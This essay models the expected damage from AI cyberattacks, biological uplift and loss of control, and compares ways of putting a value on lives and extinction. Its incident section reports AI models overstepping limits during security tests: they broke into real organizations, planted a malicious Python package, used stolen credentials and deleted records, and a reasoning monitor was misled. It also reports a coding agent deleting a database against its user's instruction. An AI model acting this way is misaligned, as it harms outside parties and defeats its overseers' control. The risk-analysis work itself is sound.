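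The best-measured input is the success rate for attacks on large companies, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of AI systems on a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed all 32 steps of the attack in 6 of 10 tries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10, and no model before 2026 had completed them all. Anterola and colleagues use Mythos Preview's 60% success rate. They also estimate the rate by multiplying the chances of passing each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%, but they do not resolve the sevenfold difference.

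Replacing 60% with 8.4% lowers the total only to about $52 billion, because $49.65 billion of it comes from common, less skilled attacks such as phishing and invoice fraud. The estimate for those attacks rests on the paper's own assumptions about how many attempts AI adds and how often they succeed.

The total also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion of harm a year as open weights, $67.9 billion if anyone could use it through the developer's servers, and $39.3 billion with safety filters. Restricting it to vetted customers would cut the figure to $0.32 billion. They acknowledge that the multipliers behind these numbers are guesses. They make a strong claim only about unrestricted public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year even if the baseline cost of cybercrime is $100 billion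 rather than $500 billion. That claim still depends on AI increasing common attacks by roughly 10% to 20%, which the paper does not measure.

### Evidence from late 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining software meant for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. NCSC officials said that the weaknesses were all familiar and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. In the formula, this is mainly a rise in N, the number of attacks, with some rise in P for organizations that neglect their defenses. The report gives little reason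 to think that h has changed.

As late as September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. By December, some security firms were turning clients away and citing AI as the cause, though Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, notes that not everyone in the industry agrees. A modeler can't derive a new value for N from these reports, because a "marked rise" could mean 20% or 200%, and a shortage of security staff only roughly indicates the number of attacks.

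The capability inputs are also becoming outdated. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest test the AI Security Institute had built.

AI's share of the damage can be hard to establish, even for a well-known attack. In late October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to the company's account in Constantin (2026), *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Eric Schiffer, the expert in Sinkewicz (2026), *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, saw the theft as a sign of a coming wave of AI hacking. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3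 billion hack*, also expects AI's main effect to come later. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

The formula can estimate AI's disputed share of the loss, but only with a guess about what would have happened without AI. If the thieves would have succeeded anyway, AI added nothing to the loss. If the AI tool raised their chance of success from 20% to 30% (invented figures), AI accounts for a third of the loss, or $2.1 billion. Theft also moves money rather than destroying it, so $6.3 billion stolen from Binance is not the same loss to the world as $6.3 billion of flood damage.

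### Attackers adapt, and defenders use AI too

Attackers respond to a better defense by striking elsewhere, whereas storms don't respond to a sea wall. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year by one method, each with a 20% chance of success, and each success does $1 million of harm. The expected loss is $20 million a year. A new defense halves their chance of success. If they carry on as before, the loss falls to $10 million. If they shift 60 of the 100 attempts to another method that works 15% of the time and does the same harm, the loss falls only to $13 million. A model that holds N and P fixed for each kind of attack will overstate what a defense achieves.

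Attackers are already adapting in ways that make past data less useful. Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build custom software for each target, which makes the culprits harder to trace. Today's AI attack tools are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

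The second difference from the climate pattern is that the same models also help defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. AI speeds up this work. But the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough to act on their own.

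Anterola and colleagues assume no defensive benefit in their main estimate, then test other values. If AI-assisted defense prevented 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from common attacks, the $67.9 billion would fall to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. In their judgment, defenders are strongest against these attacks. Restricting access to a model would also remove some of this protection, and a cost-benefit comparison would have to include that loss.

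Damage might fall as AI improves. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth. If attackers and defenders use up the stock of old, unpatched flaws, losses could peak and then decline. The DICE damage curve cannot represent such a decline, because it assumes that more warming always means more damage. Fixing the flaws can also cause damage. Johnson mentions US outages that seem to have resulted partly from the rush to install patches.

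### Biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but decline to give a figure. They treat N as effectively zero because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare. Nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical number of casualties.

An attacker must get through several stages, so the overall chance of success, P, is the product of the chances at each stage. If one stage has a 50% chance and the rest together have a 1% chance, P is 0.5%, and perfect AI help with the first stage would only double it to 1%. So far AI has helped more with information than with hands-on laboratory work, which is harder. The paper treats this protection as temporary because laboratory automation is improving and some stages have alternative routes that a simple product leaves out.

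Trials with real people test how much AI helps. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe one in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. The control group had the internet, and the other group also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the control group, 6.6% of people (about five) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% (about four) in the AI group. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

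Results on written tests are more worrying than the trial's. By April 2026, the best models scored about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts, according to Anterola and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that a model can answer questions well without being able to make a beginner competent in the laboratory. But the trial's models are also more than a year old.

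### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Because there is so little to count, researchers have asked people to estimate probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

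The institute asked a newer panel of 77 people a similar question, before and after they learned the Active Site results. This question covered accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. Parry and colleagues report that the panel had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the tasks, about five times the true figure. The 65 who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the panel members were asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%.

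The medians look steadier than the individual forecasts were. In the first round, a quarter of the newer panel put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. The participants agreed much more closely in the second round, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately.

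Expected deaths are the probability of an epidemic multiplied by the number of people it would kill. At the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, a rise in the yearly probability from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that if AI enabled many more science graduates to produce a dangerous virus and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might increase from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. The two estimates differ mostly in the number of deaths per epidemic. Righetti's figures imply an average of about 1.4 million, which a few enormous epidemics could dominate.

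### What experience can correct

Future data could correct the $68 billion estimate for cyberattacks much sooner than Righetti's $100 billion, because cybercrime produces a steady supply of cases. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses. But the worldwide estimate is 30 times larger, partly because many victims never complain to the FBI and partly because it includes spending on defense. An extra $68 billion would increase the worldwide total by 14%, and that total is known only to within a factor of ten. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting the increase by repeating the same survey every year than by trying to estimate the total more precisely.

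Even decades of records might not be enough to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic accurately. The chance of going 20 years without one is 94% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 74% if the risk is five times as high, at 1.5%.

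## Estimating the damage from loss of control over AI

There is even less historical evidence about loss of control than about engineered epidemics. Advanced chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and no AI system has permanently escaped human direction in that time. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 53%. The systems were also much weaker than today's for most of that period.

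Barrage and Nordhaus could base their climate damage curve on published loss estimates, but a damage curve for loss of control over AI would have no data at its severe end. The worst outcome may also be permanent, so nobody could use it to improve later estimates. Researchers have instead multiplied the probabilities of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, asked people to estimate the overall probability, and studied smaller incidents.

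### From a deleted database to extinction

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divide loss of control into three degrees. A deviation does limited harm and is easy to stop. For example, a coding agent deleted a whole database after its user told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports nearly stop working before people manage to take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, for example by causing extinction.

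To set the boundaries, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a dollar estimate. They based half of the estimates on existing research on similar disasters and half on their own rough calculations. The estimated losses ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They classified eight scenarios as bounded and four, all extinctions, as strict.

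Stix and colleagues set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion. They took the $1 billion threshold above which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. Their upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They found no published number for it and drew the line only as an illustration.

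The top of Stix and colleagues' scale, $550 trillion, is almost 400,000 times $1.4 billion, so a modeler has no typical loss to multiply by a probability. Each degree of loss of control needs its own probability, and they give none. They also use the same dollar estimate for how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, so their chart can't represent an event that did little damage at first but could never be reversed. They leave out the disempowerment of people who survive, because its outcome is so uncertain, although many researchers worry about it.

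### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

The best-known probability chain is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It covers AI systems that are highly capable, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith split the question of how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Each step's probability assumes all the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns of the table show the chain with each of the first five probabilities changed by 10 percentage points.

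| Step | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are able to build such systems | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
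| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six steps | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Carlsmith's figures give 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 0.1% a year if the risk is spread evenly over 48 years. It would be hard to justify answering 40% rather than 50% to any of these questions, yet changes of that size can together change the result by a factor of more than six. Someone who now regards the first two steps as certain but keeps the other estimates would get 9.9%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

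Other researchers who reviewed the argument gave their own figures for the six steps, and their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to above 75%. An interactive version of the argument, built in the modeling software Analytica, lets users compare these figures, enter their own, and replace single numbers with ranges.

Replacing Carlsmith's figures with ranges around them lowers the median result but hardly changes the mean, which is what an expected-value calculation uses. In the Analytica model, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the ranges widen. A simpler example also shows the gap between median and mean. Suppose that each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%. If the steps are independent, the median product is 2.0% and the mean is 4.7%.

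The Analytica model treats uncertainty about each step as independent, which is probably wrong. If aligning AI turns out to be very hard, several later steps become more likely too. In the example, one unknown fact could determine whether all six steps have a probability of 30% or all six have a probability of 90%. If the two cases are equally likely, the product is either 0.07% or 53%, and its mean rises from 4.7% to 27%, even though the average probability of each step is unchanged.

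Carlsmith's chain also requires several things to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues instead that several things must all go right for people to survive. If there were six such conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met, the risk of catastrophe would be 47%. People who prefer Carlsmith's version reply that humanity has survived earlier dangers without meeting any fixed list of conditions. The choice between the two depends on whether disaster is the default outcome, which is much of what the chain was supposed to help decide.

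### Asking researchers and forecasters

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so some of the difference must come from the wording or from who got which question.

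The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the epidemic surveys, had held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a year earlier. The tournament compared specialists in various risks with superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events. The two groups debated for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, and still disagreed. The institute then asked a smaller group, some very worried about AI and others very skeptical of the danger, to find out why they disagreed. Over the project, the worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

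| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |

Whatever price a government puts on extinction, the expected loss is about 8 times larger with the specialists' estimate than with the superforecasters'. It is about 170 times larger with the worried participants' estimate than with the skeptics'. The institute chose those participants because they disagreed, so the second gap doesn't represent opinion in general, but it does suggest that more discussion will not lead to agreement on a single number.

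These forecasts also predate the AI systems of 2026. More recent figures often come from individuals, like the Anthropic researcher in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026). An insider may know things that a panel doesn't, but news coverage favors alarming estimates, and we can't tell from one person's view how common it is.

### Incidents as early warnings

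In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records there.

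Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between AI agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what had happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described three of the incidents in July, when it considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, a view it changed within two months. All four incidents look like deviations on the scale used by Stix and colleagues, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests losses anywhere near $1.4 billion.

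Nuclear engineers have a method for learning from near misses like these. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analyzed incidents at power plants using a map of the known routes from a first fault to a damaged reactor core. When a pump fails, for example, analysts mark it as failed on the map and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. They call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. This lets regulators identify which plants came closest to a meltdown, even though meltdowns are very rare.

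Part of this applies to AI. Anthropic restarted its models from points within the incidents to see what else they might have done. One model had stopped its attack after realizing the target was real, but in most re-runs it carried on. Benton (2026) likewise points to luck, arguing in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that it partly explains why Anthropic has had nothing as severe as the attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

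A modeler could use figures like these to estimate how often such break-ins would happen. Suppose a company runs 100,000 risky tests a year, one in 10,000 has an open connection by mistake, and monitoring misses a third of harmful actions (all invented figures). The company would have about 2.7 undetected break-ins a year at the 80% rate (100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.8 × 1/3) and one at the 30% rate.

An estimate of catastrophic damage would also need the chance that a break-in grows until nobody can contain it. Reactor analysts can work out the final steps of an accident from a known design and long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable account of how an AI break-in would escalate, and developers replace their AI systems every few months.

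AI safeguards may also fail together. Anthropic tested a type of monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's faulty reasoning also misled the monitor. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would both fail in 1% of cases if their failures were independent, but in as many as 10% if they fail for the same reason.

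Even the rate of incidents depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity for one. Anthropic found its first three incidents in about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, or one per 47,000. When it widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it found four incidents of that severity, or one per 120 million. The rate was far higher when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute's figure is the most useful of the three for a company planning to run agents online without safeguards, but it would badly overstate the risk from ordinary chatbot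 use.

### Why a low estimate may not last

Anthropic also publishes overall judgments of the risk from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of autonomous AI actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible." By August 2026 the company's rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low," according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These ratings are not numerical, so a modeler cannot multiply them by a loss to calculate expected damage.

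METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the newer judgment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

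Why an estimate is low matters as much as the estimate itself. As a simple example, suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model is capable of causing one, is misaligned, and gets past its safeguards.

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once models are fully capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low because capabilities are limited | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.025% | 25% |
| Low because alignment and safeguards work | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.025% | 0.05% |

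Both rows start with the same risk, but when the models become fully capable, the risk rises a thousandfold in the first row and only doubles in the second. The real difference might be smaller, since more capable models may also be harder to align and to guard. But METR's judgment resembles the first row, so it is a poor basis for estimating the risk from later models.

Capabilities are also changing quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If AI speeds up AI research, the limits on capability that kept the October estimate low could disappear sooner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in capabilities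 and behavior among its limitations. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company had argued a year earlier that its low estimate also covered future models within a stated scope. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

### Whether to use elicited probabilities

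The main argument for using people's estimates is that a model has to use some number. If a government leaves loss of control out of its total because the probability is unknown, it has in effect set the probability to zero, which hardly any of the people surveyed would accept. Climate modelers also rely on judgment where evidence is lacking, as Barrage and Nordhaus did when they added 0.5% of output for missing damages. Two people can also use a chain like Carlsmith's to find which step they disagree about. A decision model of that general kind helped 20 of 22 organizations agree on a plan for old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, though engineers and biologists could measure many of its inputs.

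The case against using these estimates is that nobody can tell whose are accurate. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and their forecasting skill may not extend to an unprecedented event decades away. AI specialists know the technology better, but some chose the field because they were already worried about AI. Cotra adds that the underlying evidence is weak, because it is hard to tell whether a model has become safer or only learned to do well on safety tests.

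It is better to run the whole comparison once with each group's median, 0.12% and 20%, and see whether loss of control changes rank against labor disruption and weapons misuse. Averaging the two medians would hide the groups' disagreement, because the result, about 10%, is far from both and comes almost entirely from the more worried group's estimate.

Forecasters could also make yearly predictions about bounded events, such as whether an AI system acting outside human direction will cause more than $1.4 billion of damage. These predictions could be checked against what happened, but they might not do much to resolve disagreement about extinction, because superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament agreed on many shorter-term questions about AI and still disagreed about extinction.

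## Putting lost income and lost lives on one scale

The estimates so far are in dollars, years of earnings, deaths and probabilities of extinction. To compare them, a government needs an exchange rate between money and lives, and US regulators have used one for decades.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with a group of 100,000 people. Suppose each would pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2021) gives the same $14.2 million as its current figure, for 2025, up from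 $9.1 million for 2012.

Economists get these figures from surveys and from choices people make, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. The results vary a good deal. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, put the usual range at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. One study of American soldiers' re-enlistment decisions implied only $3 million to $4 million. The formula is:

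VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

Here w is a person's wealth and p is their chance of dying. The wealth produces welfare u(w) if the person lives and v(w) if they die and the money goes to their heirs. The numerator is the welfare that a death destroys, and the denominator is the welfare from one more dollar, so the fraction is in dollars. DICE converts welfare to dollars in the same way when it calculates the social cost of carbon.

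With a value of a statistical life (VSL), a modeler can include deaths in the damage from labor disruption. At the rates seen after the Pennsylvania layoffs, 20 million layoffs would cause 40,000 to 80,000 extra deaths in the first year. At $14.2 million each, those deaths would cost $0.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion. If the workers had earned $40,000 a year and were laid off in a strong job market, they would lose about $1.1 trillion in earnings over 20 years. The Pennsylvania rates are probably too high for most workers, but even rates a quarter as high would add substantially to the damage.

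### Deaths as a fall in consumption

Climate models count damage as lost consumption, so an AI model built the same way would need deaths in that form. Martin and Pindyck ask how far a living person's consumption would have to fall to reduce welfare as much as a death does. Their answer is:

ε = [m × (η − 1) + 1]^(1/(1−η))

ε is the share of consumption that the person would have left, and m is the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption. With m at 7 and η at 2, ε is 0.125, so a death counts the same as a lifelong cut of 87.5%.

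The same reasoning gives the loss to a whole society when a catastrophe kills a fraction k of its members:

equivalent fall in everyone's consumption = 1 − [m × k × (η − 1) + 1]^(1/(1−η))

Killing 5% of the population, about the toll of the 1918 flu in Europe and the United States, is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. Killing 10% is as bad as a 41% fall. The 1918 flu barely changed output or survivors' consumption, so a damage function based on output alone would have shown almost no loss.

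Martin and Pindyck then built a model in which pandemics and deep recessions arrive at random. In the milder version, a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. People in the model would permanently give up around 10% of their consumption to eliminate pandemics. If pandemics came twice as often and recessions were also worse, they would give up 18%. About a third of the 10% comes from the danger of recessions, which make people poorer and so less able to bear another loss. The VSL matters even more, since lowering m from 7 to 3 roughly halves these figures.

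### How much to spend against extinction

The fullest attempt to apply this method to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the danger from AI is at least that large.

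Jones's model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption, c, and spending to reduce a one-time risk of extinction, x. The best division satisfies this first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the welfare from the last dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the amount by which the last dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, V is the welfare from the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it. If the right side were larger, moving a dollar from consumption to safety would make the person better off. Jones rearranges the condition into three factors:

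spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously guesses that it is 0.01, and he takes the risk to be 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

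The full model gives a much larger answer. In its baseline, spending can eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that half:

risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−6.93x))

Now x is the share of GDP spent on safety in each of the ten years before the danger arrives. The best share is 15.8%, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share rises from 1.8% to 15.8% almost entirely because effectiveness is 0.275 at the optimum rather than 0.01. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety work reduces the risk of extinction, so there is little evidence for either number.

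| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones, puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. In 33% of the runs the best amount was zero. When Jones raised the ceiling on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for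 the inputs, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the other inputs at their baseline values, that happens at any risk below about 0.24%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median risk was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the worried participants. In Jones's equation, a 0.12% risk implies spending nothing, and a 20% risk implies spending about 46% of GDP every year for a decade. (Both groups were forecasting to 2100, so their ten-year risks would be lower.) The equation is most useful for showing how much the best level of spending depends on the probability.

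Other models also give very high values. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that people would give up 70% or more of their yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That is the most they would pay to eliminate the risk, whereas Jones calculates how much to spend when spending can only reduce it.

It is also unclear what the money would buy. Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the work, argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically. If so, the cost would be lost growth, which Jones's curve of risk against spending does not describe.

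### Future generations and present lives

In his baseline, Jones gives no value to anyone born later. To include them, he adds a term to V. In his example, he counts only as many future people as are alive today and values each whole life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples what is at stake and raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. In the random runs, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%.

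Counting only one future generation is a very modest assumption. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, point out that trillions of people might live if humanity survives. If the formula counted that many people, almost any sacrifice today would pass the test.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should not reason this way. Many voters do not regard the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss, and a democratic government could not sustain a policy that demanded extreme sacrifices from the living for the sake of future people. They argue that such a policy is unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They consider a ten-year program, costing the United States up to $400 billion, to reduce the risk of nuclear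 war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

1. The program lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
2. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
4. At $7 million each, the low end of the Transportation Department's range at the time, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
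5. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, its present value is $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the program passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. With the preferred inputs (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

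The first step is the weak one, because the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment that Shulman and Thornley support mainly by arguing that it is a low bar. But the program would still break even if the reduction were only 0.062 points. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On their cautious assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000.

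This makes a better case for a first increase in AI safety spending than Jones's model does, because it holds even if each dollar achieves very little. But it doesn't support spending on his scale. One percent of US GDP for ten years would be about 300 times as much as $10 billion, and the later dollars would almost certainly achieve less than the first ones.

### Using a price for small risks on very large ones

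The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024) say that the agency uses the VSL for policies that make marginal changes to relatively small risks. Extinction is a very different case. Martin and Pindyck point out that the VSL would value the lives of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion, which is more than Americans could pay, since the country's GDP over the next 40 years has a present value of about $800 trillion.

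For large risks, the VSL can be wrong in both directions. At the current rate, it values removing a 50% chance of death at $7.1 million, which is more than most people will ever earn, so it overstates what they can pay to escape the risk. But hardly anyone would accept $7.1 million to take on that risk, so the VSL also understates the compensation they would demand.

The consumption formula avoids impossible totals, since nobody can lose more than 100% of their consumption. But with η at 3, it treats a death as equal to a fall to 26% of normal consumption. This is hard to believe, and Martin and Pindyck themselves remark that most people would much rather live on 25% of normal consumption than die. The implausible result arises because the formula extrapolates from the price people put on tiny risks of death to death itself.

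Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests Jones's value of life against government spending on another extinction risk, asteroids. She roughly estimates that the United States spent $3 billion on planetary defense and cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,080 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million. If his baseline valued a life at a tenth as much, the optimal spending on AI risk would be zero.

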